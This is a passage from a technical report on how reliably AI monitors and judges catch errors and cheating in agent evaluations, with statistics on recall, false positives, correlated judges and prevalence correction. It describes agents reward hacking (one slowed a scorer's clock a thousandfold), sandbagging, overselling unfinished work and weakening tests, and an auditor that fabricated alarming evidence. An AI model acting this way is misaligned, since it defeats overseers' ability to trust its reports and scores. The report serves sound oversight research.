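Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If each behaviour occurred in 2% of transcripts, 26% of the reward-hacking flags and 24% of the sandbagging flags would be correct. METR warns that the share of misbehaviour in MALT is weak evidence of its real frequency, because of how staff searched for examples.

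The dataset also contains 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed benign but did not fully review. METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, which is enough to badly distort a false-positive rate. If all the mislabelled transcripts contained reward hacking, a monitor with 87% recall would correctly flag about 430 of them, and each of those flags would count as a false alarm. A true false-positive rate of 5% would then look like 10%. METR avoided this by scoring the monitors only on reviewed transcripts.

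Some misses were blatant. One agent, told to make a program run faster, slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of 1,000. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and praised the agent's legitimate optimizations. A lower threshold would have caught this case only by flagging every transcript.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so the results would be comparable.

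Detection of sandbagging therefore barely improved on METR's 78%. Detection of reward hacking improved more, but perhaps not because of the newer models. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, and GPT-5 was already METR's best monitor in 2025. If that figure is right, some of the gain must come from differences in the set-up or the choice of transcripts.

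Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they had to review. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, or 40% precision. With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, that precision would correspond to a prevalence of about 3.3%.

They conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. This makes sense, because an estimate can be corrected for false flags without identifying each one. The correction is necessary because, at 2% prevalence, an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 7% of transcripts.

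### A measured prevalence near 2%

The 2% in the example is close to what one study found in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often a language-model judge found two kinds of misbehaviour in these sessions: overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a test or review without permission. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences.

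| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These rates measure misbehaviour in coding sessions rather than wrong verdicts in evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to a checker looking for either. If 95 of the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions contained severe monitor evasion, an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would correctly flag 76 of them and wrongly flag about 245 other sessions.

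A judge needs a much lower false-positive rate than that to measure a prevalence of 2% just by counting its flags. If Transluce's judge had wrongly flagged even 1% of clean sessions, about half of its monitor evasion cases in SWE-chat would have been false alarms.

Zhang's team mainly tried to avoid false positives among severe cases. They ran draft instructions for the judge on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge called severe, and rewrote the instructions. Later they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe finding and decide whether it should stand, then reviewed the disagreements themselves. The final instructions, printed in the longer version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, tell the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence and to treat unknowns as not severe. This should reduce false positives, but the judge will also miss some severe cases that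 leave little evidence in the transcript.

Transluce's own sessions provide a rough check on the judge, even without reference labels. The judge flagged 0.0% of the 3,671 sessions for severe monitor evasion, after rounding, which means at most one flag. Even if that flag was false, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would be about 0.13%. At that rate, the judge would have raised six or seven false flags in SWE-chat, and about 93% of its flags there would have been right.

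This assumes that clean sessions in the two collections are equally likely to confuse the judge. For example, Transluce's staff may have given their agents fewer mandatory reviews to skip, which would leave fewer borderline cases. Sessions from one organisation also resemble each other, so the true upper bound is probably higher. Still, when a checker flags very few sessions in a large collection, that low flag rate limits its false-positive rate on the collection, because there can't be more false flags than flags.

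### Choosing a threshold

If a checker gives a score, the evaluator has to choose the threshold at which the checker flags a verdict. A lower threshold catches more wrong verdicts but also flags more correct ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups completely. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. These are good scores, but most of the area comes from thresholds that would be unusable when wrong verdicts are rare. In the 10,000-verdict example, 90% precision requires a false-positive rate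 below 0.22%, so only that part of the curve matters.

METR's monitors rarely used scores between 0 and 10. If most scores are at the extremes, moving the threshold from 4 to 6 hardly changes which results are flagged, so the evaluator cannot get a particular false-positive rate just by adjusting the threshold.

A threshold that works on one set of cases may do harm on another. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an auditor that labels an agent's individual actions and flags the whole record if it finds one malicious action or three different suspicious ones. The rule about three suspicious actions added eight correct detections and one false positive on the test data, but two correct detections and five false positives on the validation data. An evaluator who had seen only the validation data might well have dropped the rule.

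### Which error to hold fixed

No threshold minimizes both error rates, so a common approach, known as Neyman–Pearson, is to limit one and then make the other as low as possible. Which one to limit depends on what happens after a flag. If a flagged attempt automatically scores zero, nobody will correct the false flags, so the evaluator should limit the false-positive rate. If people review every flag, the evaluator can base the limit on how many flags they have time to read, as METR did. If missing errors is unacceptable, the evaluator would instead limit the miss rate and find enough reviewers for the resulting flags.

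*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson approach to checking AI-written solutions to mathematical problems. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, and wrongly discarding one could lose a discovery. The researchers therefore limit the share of valid solutions that their checker rejects, and within that limit try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. The paper counts valid solutions as positives, so its "false-negative rate" is this report's false-positive rate, and its "true-negative rate" is this report's recall.

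Their system, OSVerify, splits the checking into two steps. A language model first searches the whole solution and progressively smaller parts of it for possible errors. A validator then judges whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution, and the system rejects the solution if any error passes this test. With the model gpt-oss-120b, recall at three limits on the false-positive rate was:

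| Benchmark | Limit of 0% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| H2V | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 50% | 58% | 61% |

With the same 5% limit on false positives, the miss rate was 15% on H2V, 30% on Putnam100 and 42% on FirstProof-Eval. The Putnam100 figure was unstable, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across resampling trials, compared with about 3 points or less for the other two. A checker's 5% false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it will miss on a new kind of material.

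A strict limit on false alarms can reduce recall to 0%, as the table shows. On Putnam100, every threshold that rejected any solutions also rejected at least one valid one, so the validator could meet the limit only by rejecting nothing. After the researchers trained it to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones, recall at the same limit rose to 86%.

These differences matter to the experts who review whatever the checker accepts. If v is the share of solutions that are valid, then:

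Solutions reviewed per valid one found = 1 + [(1 − v) × miss rate] ÷ [v × (1 − false-positive rate)]

If 2% of solutions are valid and the checker's false-positive rate is 5%, experts would read about 9 solutions for each valid one on H2V, 16 on Putnam100 and 23 on FirstProof-Eval. With no checker, they would read 50.

Nie and colleagues distinguish between moving the threshold and improving the checker. Having the same model vote more times on the whole solution helped only up to a point. Asking about one specific suspected error worked better. On FirstProof-Eval, the AUC was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual suspected errors.

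The researchers set each limit using the benchmark's known answers. In practice, an evaluator has to choose the threshold from a labelled sample or borrow it from similar problems, and the false-positive rate on new cases may exceed the limit.

### False alarms on honest failures

Checkers that look for cheating can mistake incompetence for it. An agent may get a higher score than its work deserves because it manipulated the scoring or because the grader missed its mistakes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) presents a test of whether monitors can tell the difference.

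The agent had to match customer orders to delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing required orders from the list or by marking orders complete without citing their delivery records. An agent that recorded wrong quantities from the right records could get the same inflated score without cheating.

Kezendirane labeled each attempt by replaying the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment and checking for either form of cheating. To determine whether the cheating had worked, a second calculation undid it in the final state and checked whether the score dropped. The labels describe only the agent's actions, so they cannot show whether it intended to cheat.

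Kezendirane wrote down the criteria before collecting the data. The main one required the monitor to reach an AUC of at least 0.70 in distinguishing attempts to cheat from honest failures that had inflated scores, and to flag no more than 20% of all honest failures. Another criterion was whether a new prompt could cut false alarms by at least 10 percentage points while lowering recall by no more than 20 points.

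The small model Llama 3.1 8B made the first 60 attempts. It tried to cheat in 14, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. The other two used a different trick and did not count. Kezendirane tried two prompts. The "list" prompt defined manipulation as only the two forbidden actions, which it named. The "effect" prompt defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress.

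| Monitor and prompt | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, list | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt for Llama 8B replaced false alarms with misses, and neither prompt met the main criterion. Gemini met it with both prompts. Its AUC was 0.80, but with only 14 attempts to cheat, the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93, which is limited evidence that the true AUC exceeds 0.70. The two fixed rules did best, which is unsurprising because they use the same definitions of cheating as the labels.

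Gemini's results look less impressive when cheating is rare. With the effect prompt, it flagged 1 of 44 honest attempts, or 2.3%, and caught 64% of the cheating. If 2% of attempts were cheating, its precision would be about 37%. The confidence interval for that false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 11.8%, so precision could be anywhere from 77% down to 10%.

A later study in the same paper shows how a low base rate reduces precision. Another small agent produced 162 honest failures, 113 honest successes and only 4 attempts to cheat. Llama 8B with the list prompt flagged 77 of the failures and 39 of the successes. Even if it also flagged all 4 attempts to cheat, only 4 of its 120 flags would be correct, a precision of 3.3%.

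In 160 of the 162 failures, the visible score was lower than the agent's real progress because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete. Inflated scores therefore did not cause those false alarms. The monitor also flagged about a third of the honest successes, so it seems to have raised alarms about ordinary work in general.

A checker can correctly flag a wrong verdict but mistakenly attribute it to cheating. Suppose an attempt is marked "solved" when the agent made an honest mistake. Flagging it as reward hacking would lead the evaluator to correct the score, but it would also inflate the published reward-hacking rate. An evaluator who wants to report both the score and this rate should ask the checker separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated the score, as the effect prompt does.

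Few false alarms can also mean that a monitor flags too little. Kezendirane tested a third trick that neither prompt named, in which the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them to raise its average. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but flagged none of 25 such attempts with either prompt. Llama 8B flagged all 25, although its explanations described actions the agent had never taken. When given the full log without added summaries of what had changed, Llama 8B also correctly left 25 honest attempts unflagged.

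### Cutting false flags without changing the threshold

CAISI deliberately made the first reviewers in its transcript-review tool overzealous. Some flagged every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff then read the flags and refined the criteria. They reasoned that they could remove false positives later but might never learn about a type of cheating the reviewers had missed.

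Many false flags came from missing information. The reviewer models struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the outcome too. The reviewers also flagged legitimate solutions to security exercises, where designers hide the target string in many different places. Giving them the benchmark's solution files and explanations made them much more reliable.

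But extra information does not always help. Kezendirane gave the monitors a summary of how each action had changed the order list, with details that nearly gave away the answer. With the list prompt, Llama 8B caught 13 attempts to cheat instead of 10, but it also flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. Gemini caught 6 instead of 10, and its false alarms did not change.

CAISI also found that some of its own rules were unclear or too broad. The instructions for CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws, had limited agents to the material provided, but CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. They also require agents to use the specified flaw and tell them that merely overwhelming the server counts as failure.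 The updated instructions reduced the tool's false positives.

Examples also helped, particularly of behaviour that the reviewers should not flag. CAISI listed examples of behaviour to flag and behaviour not to flag for each benchmark. Transluce's instructions include similar counterexamples, such as an agent that fixes a bug exposed by a failing test, runs the full set of tests and accurately reports the result.

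Counterexamples also matter when training a checker. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. With simple rewards for alarming or correct findings, it learned to fabricate alarming evidence or state conclusions it had not established. They switched to a reward based on comparing pairs of investigations, but still had to include models without hidden bad behaviour to keep false positives low.

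CAISI does not report error rates from before and after its changes, so the size of each improvement is unknown. It stores the labels from human review for later validation. Those labels can be used to check whether a new rule or counterexample has also stopped the automated reviewers from flagging real cheating, but only for kinds of cheating that someone has already found.

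## Using several checkers, and what their agreement shows

A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses and help an evaluator discard false flags. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the checkers' decisions and on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Three rules for combining flags

Suppose each of three checkers wrongly flags 5% of correct verdicts and misses 20% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, the probabilities multiply:

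| The evaluator flags a verdict if | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any checker flags it | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| At least two flag it | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% |
| All three flag it | 0.05³ = 0.01% | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% |

Flagging an item when any checker objects almost eliminates misses but nearly triples the false alarms. This rule suits evaluations where people read every flag, as CAISI's staff did with their reviewer models, which flagged too readily. Flagging an item only when every checker objects almost eliminates false alarms but misses half the errors. Aggarwal and Hu used this second rule with two models.

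Majority voting improves both rates. In the example of 10,000 verdicts with 200 wrong ones, a single checker would raise 160 correct flags and 490 false ones. The majority would raise 179 correct flags and 71 false ones, which increases precision from 25% to 72%.

Now suppose that on a random 40% of verdicts all three checkers make the same decision, and on the rest they still decide independently. Each checker's error rates stay the same, but the correlation between any two checkers' errors is now 0.4.

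| Rule | False-positive rate, independent | False-positive rate, shared mistakes | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 2.0% | 48.8% | 37.3% |

When the checkers share mistakes, the majority's precision falls to 42%. The precision of unanimous flags falls most, from 99% with independent mistakes to 39% with shared ones. Requiring unanimity then prevents hardly any more false alarms than requiring a majority, and it misses far more errors. If the checkers always agreed, every rule would give the same rates as a single checker.

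### How often models make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.4 is close to the 0.39 that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The earlier formula for the effective sample size of repeated runs also applies to judges, so k judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] independent judges. With ρ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

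Many items were deliberately included because people disagree about them, so some of these "mistakes" are debatable. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a benchmark whose answers were more clear-cut. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation.

Combining graders brought no benefit in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*. In that 2026 study, three models scored about 1,000 short answers. The models made 154, 159 and 169 errors, and their combined score was wrong on 156 answers. All three models were wrong on 89 answers, compared with about 4 if their errors had been independent.

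Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to explain why a lower correlation may achieve little. For two checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses:

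Share of wrong verdicts both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term remains even if the correlation is zero, and only better checkers can shrink it. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

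The errors of some recent models overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking agents' work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both make, independent checkers that each err 20% of the time would overlap by 11%, so the models' errors are probably still somewhat correlated. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Pairing a strict checker with a lenient one can therefore expose errors that two lenient checkers would share.

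### Judges that approve too easily

Lenient judges are common. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If such a judge were used to check comments marked "valid", it would have a false-positive rate below 4% and a miss rate above 75%.

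Overall accuracy hides how often a judge fails to reject invalid comments, because only about 7.6% of the labelled comments were invalid. A judge that accepted every comment would be right 92.4% of the time. One that accepted 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones would be right 90.6% of the time.

Majority voting rejected only 19% of the invalid comments, so Jain and colleagues proposed a veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges object. The veto caught 31% of the invalid comments and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. They mainly wanted to estimate what share of a model's comments are valid. The veto's estimates were off by at most 2.8 percentage points across all six labelled models, while the worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 points.

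The veto misses 69% of invalid comments, but its estimates of the share of valid comments are still close because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With 7.6% of comments invalid, it wrongly accepts about 5% of all comments and wrongly rejects about 4%. If 30% were invalid, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 88% valid instead of 70%. The researchers also needed labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

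Their other remedy was a regression that uses labelled comments to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid ones, then corrects for both rates. It uses the same equation as the adjustment for strict maintainers in METR's study of patches. With labels for five models' comments, the largest error on the remaining model was 1.2 points on average. With one labelled set, the results were about as good as the veto's. With no labels, the error was 15.8 points.

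More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, and no voting rule can recover an error that every judge misses. If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, only about 2% would have got past all 14. The judges unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid comments, so rejecting every comment that any judge objected to would have discarded up to 42% of the valid ones.

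*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds the same tendency in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and often overlooked a small error in a nearly correct solution. They were often worse at checking answers than at solving the same problems, though explicit marking criteria made their checking more accurate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning, which may explain why different checkers miss the same errors. A checker that reasons like the grader is therefore likely to repeat the grader's mistakes.

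The judges in *Beyond Consensus* are old models, none newer than the Gemini 2.5 generation, and findings about language models often go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Of ten findings about models as judges and reviewers, three had persisted or grown stronger, including judges' preference for their own output. A miss rate of 75% is therefore a poor guess for a current checker, and the best one on Harbor's test set missed only 1.1% of hacks. It is still worth using planted errors to test for the tendency to approve.

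### When every model contradicts the answer key

Agreement between models can also expose errors in the reference answers. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the key was wrong on 63 of them and that six remained unresolved. The models were right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other.

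Unanimous disagreement therefore had a precision of at least 91% (82% to 96%) as a check on the key. But it missed 60% of the 85 keys in this set that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected, since the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of them. Those 34 are better supported than the other 29 of the 63, which Yue and Vance judged themselves.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kohli's, in which unanimous judges were wrong 9% of the time. When models unanimously disagree with a key, usually either the key is wrong or the models made the same mistake, and which is more likely depends on the questions and the models. On the MMLU questions, the key could have been right in at most 6 of the 69 cases.

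Shared mistakes are much more common on harder material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports tests that compared eight candidate answers to each medical question. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers contradicted the key, which is 23% of all the questions. Unless almost a quarter of the keys are wrong, most of these must be shared mistakes. On three easier sets, between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers contradicted the key.

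*From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models all missed 107 medical questions, and that at least eight of them chose the same answer on 94 of these. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 (61%), but for only 13% of the questions that divided the four leading models. No clinician checked these judgments, and Claude Opus 5.5 may share the other models' mistakes.

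When every checker disagrees with a verdict, that is a good reason to recheck it, but not to reverse it automatically. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found that two had wrong answer keys. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

Documents that argue against the consensus can also help separate the two explanations. When *Unanimously Wrong* supplied such documents and asked again, the answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where the consensus was wrong and 3% to 6% of cases where it was right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without supplying documents changed none of 746 answers.

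### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Comparing the problems two checkers found gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes the figures for such an estimate. METR checked a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, for reward hacking, using a heuristic that flagged unusually high scores and a language-model monitor. Both methods found the same two real cases. The monitor found two more, and the score heuristic found one more.

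The monitor thus found two of the heuristic's three cases. If it found two-thirds of all the cases, its own four imply a total of six:

Estimated total = cases found by A × cases found by B ÷ cases found by both = 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6

The two methods found five cases between them, and both missed an estimated one more. With so few cases, this estimate is very uncertain, and a 95% interval for the total number of cases runs from 5 to about 37.

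The calculation also assumes that a case found by one method is no more likely than other cases to be found by the second. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong verdicts are blatant and 50 are subtle, and each of two checkers catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each checker finds 50 wrong verdicts, and 41 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61, when the true total is 100.

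METR's estimate could be too low for the same reason. The score heuristic cannot find failed attempts to cheat, because they don't produce high scores. If the monitor also caught failed attempts less often than successful ones, the real total would be above six. METR concluded that it might be significantly underestimating the amount of reward hacking. False flags would make the estimate too high, because a mistaken case usually appears on only one list and makes the overlap look smaller. METR avoided this by reviewing flagged runs by hand.

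The MMLU results allow a more precise estimate. The expert review found 85 wrong keys, unanimous disagreement among the models found 63, and 34 of these were found by both. Together the two methods found 114, and their overlap implies a total of about 158 wrong keys (roughly 130 to 185) among the 5,406 questions. The true number is likely higher, since experts and models probably both find blatant errors more easily.

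### Estimating error rates from votes alone

Without any labels, an evaluator cannot estimate the error rates of several checkers just from the share of cases that each one accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 92% of one model's comments and 94% of another's. If the judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 76% of invalid ones, then 80% of the first model's comments and 90% of the second's are valid. But if it accepts only 56% of invalid comments, the shares are 90% and 95%. Adding more judges of this kind would not show which pair of shares is right, because both pairs can fit every judge's results if each judge's acceptance rate for invalid comments is also unknown. This helps to explain why the regression in *Beyond Consensus* did so badly with no labels, even though it had 196 acceptance rates to estimate 42 unknowns.

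The votes on individual verdicts contain more information. Latent-class models use them by treating the correctness of each verdict as a hidden category. The best-known of these models comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. For a particular combination of flags, such as "A and B flag the verdict, C upholds it":

Share of verdicts with these votes = prevalence × (product of each checker's chance of voting this way on a wrong verdict) + (1 − prevalence) × (product of each checker's chance of voting this way on a correct verdict)

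The software typically starts with the majority's decisions as provisional labels. It calculates each checker's error rates against those labels, uses the rates to update the probability that each verdict is wrong, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

With three checkers, the two error rates for each checker plus the prevalence make seven unknowns. The checkers' votes can form eight combinations. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns. Two checkers would provide only three independent shares for five unknowns. The evaluator must also assume that the checkers generally do better than chance, because the same votes would fit equally well if "correct" and "wrong" were swapped.

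The crucial assumption is in the multiplication. Once we know whether a verdict is correct, one checker's mistake must tell us nothing about whether another checker also made one. The earlier example with shared mistakes breaks this assumption, and for the average vote counts it would produce, the model gives these estimates:

| | True value | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2.0% | 3.9% |
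| False-positive rate of each checker | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Miss rate of each checker | 20.0% | 6.2% |

The model treats most unanimous false flags as real errors, which nearly doubles the estimated prevalence, and it treats most shared misses as correct verdicts. Every checker therefore looks better than it is. The evaluator couldn't detect the problem from the data, because the estimates reproduce the votes exactly. A fourth checker would provide 15 independent shares for nine unknowns, enough to test the fit, although a good fit still wouldn't prove independence.

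Tests on real models show the same weakness. When Kohli used the Dawid–Skene method to combine the nine judges' votes, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on one dataset and fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on another. Gorbett and colleagues found that, on a dataset of film reviews, the method usually underestimated how often two models accepted the same false claim.

A more modest proposal doesn't assume that the checkers' errors are independent. Each model judges both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. An evaluator could adapt this by asking each checker in one session whether "solved" is the right verdict on an attempt, and in a separate session whether "failed" is.

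The rate of shared errors is at least the share of pairs where this happens. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. The rest were mostly cases where at least one model consistently chose the wrong claim over the right one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that how often both models do this cannot be determined from the votes alone, because swapping which claim is true would leave every vote unchanged.

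### What the impossibility theorem covers

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a theorem about estimating a model's calibration without labels. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, its calibration gap at that level is −20 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of this gap over the model's answers.

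Let Δ(p) be the gap at confidence p, and suppose that it changes by at most L times any change in confidence. Let V be any estimate of the ECE based on the inputs, the model's confidence scores and any other signals derived from the model, but no true labels. The theorem states:

Largest expected value of |V − ECE(Δ)|, over all permitted Δ ≥ min(L, 1) ÷ 2

For L of 1 or more, the worst-case error is therefore at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A corollary applies the same bound to a separate judge model that is given only the inputs and outputs, however capable it is and however many cases it judges.

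The proof compares a world where the gap is zero everywhere with one where it is min(L, 1) everywhere. The inputs and the model's outputs are identical in both worlds, so any estimate made without labels is the same in both and must be wrong by at least half the difference between the two gaps in one of them.

The second world is not always possible. A model that gives 90% confidence cannot have a gap of +1, because its accuracy would have to be 190%. Using an accuracy of zero instead fixes the argument. The bound for a model that is always 90% confident is then slightly smaller, at 0.45, so such estimates can still be badly wrong.

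The theorem is about calibration error and doesn't quantify a checker's false-positive rate or miss rate, but similar reasoning applies to them. If a checker flags 686 of 10,000 verdicts, the flags could all be right or all be wrong, and it is impossible to calculate which without further assumptions or labels showing which verdicts are correct.

But a worst-case bound does not show how large the error usually is. The theorem is also compatible with methods that use assumptions to rule out some of the possible worlds, as Dawid–Skene does, and with minimum error rates based on contradictions. Wang says self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration, which is a stronger claim than a worst-case bound supports. A model's signals can still help find mistakes. In Wang's tests on MMLU, models were more often right when they were more confident.

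If the evaluator labels a random sample of verdicts as right or wrong, there is no need to assume that the checkers are independent. The evaluator can treat the combined rule as a single checker and estimate its error rates from the sample, grouping the verdicts by how many checkers flagged them. The sample has to include verdicts that every checker upheld. In the example with shared mistakes, every checker upheld 17 of the 200 wrong verdicts, compared with fewer than 2 if the checkers were independent.

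## Correcting the published result for the pass's errors

An evaluator who knows the checker's false-positive rate and miss rate can estimate the number of wrong verdicts from the number of flags.

### From flags to wrong verdicts

The checker flags most wrong verdicts and a few correct ones, so:

Flagged share = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for the prevalence gives:

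Prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. It is the same equation as the adjustment for METR's strict maintainers, rewritten for flags. In the running example, the checker flags 6.86% of verdicts, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 2%. The formula gives (6.86% − 5%) ÷ (100% − 5% − 2%) = 2%, which is the true prevalence.

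The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate the evaluator assumes | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.9% |
| 7% | −0.2%, which is impossible |

An error of one percentage point changes the estimate by about half. The miss rate matters much less here, since assuming 12% instead of 2% would raise the estimate only to 2.2%.

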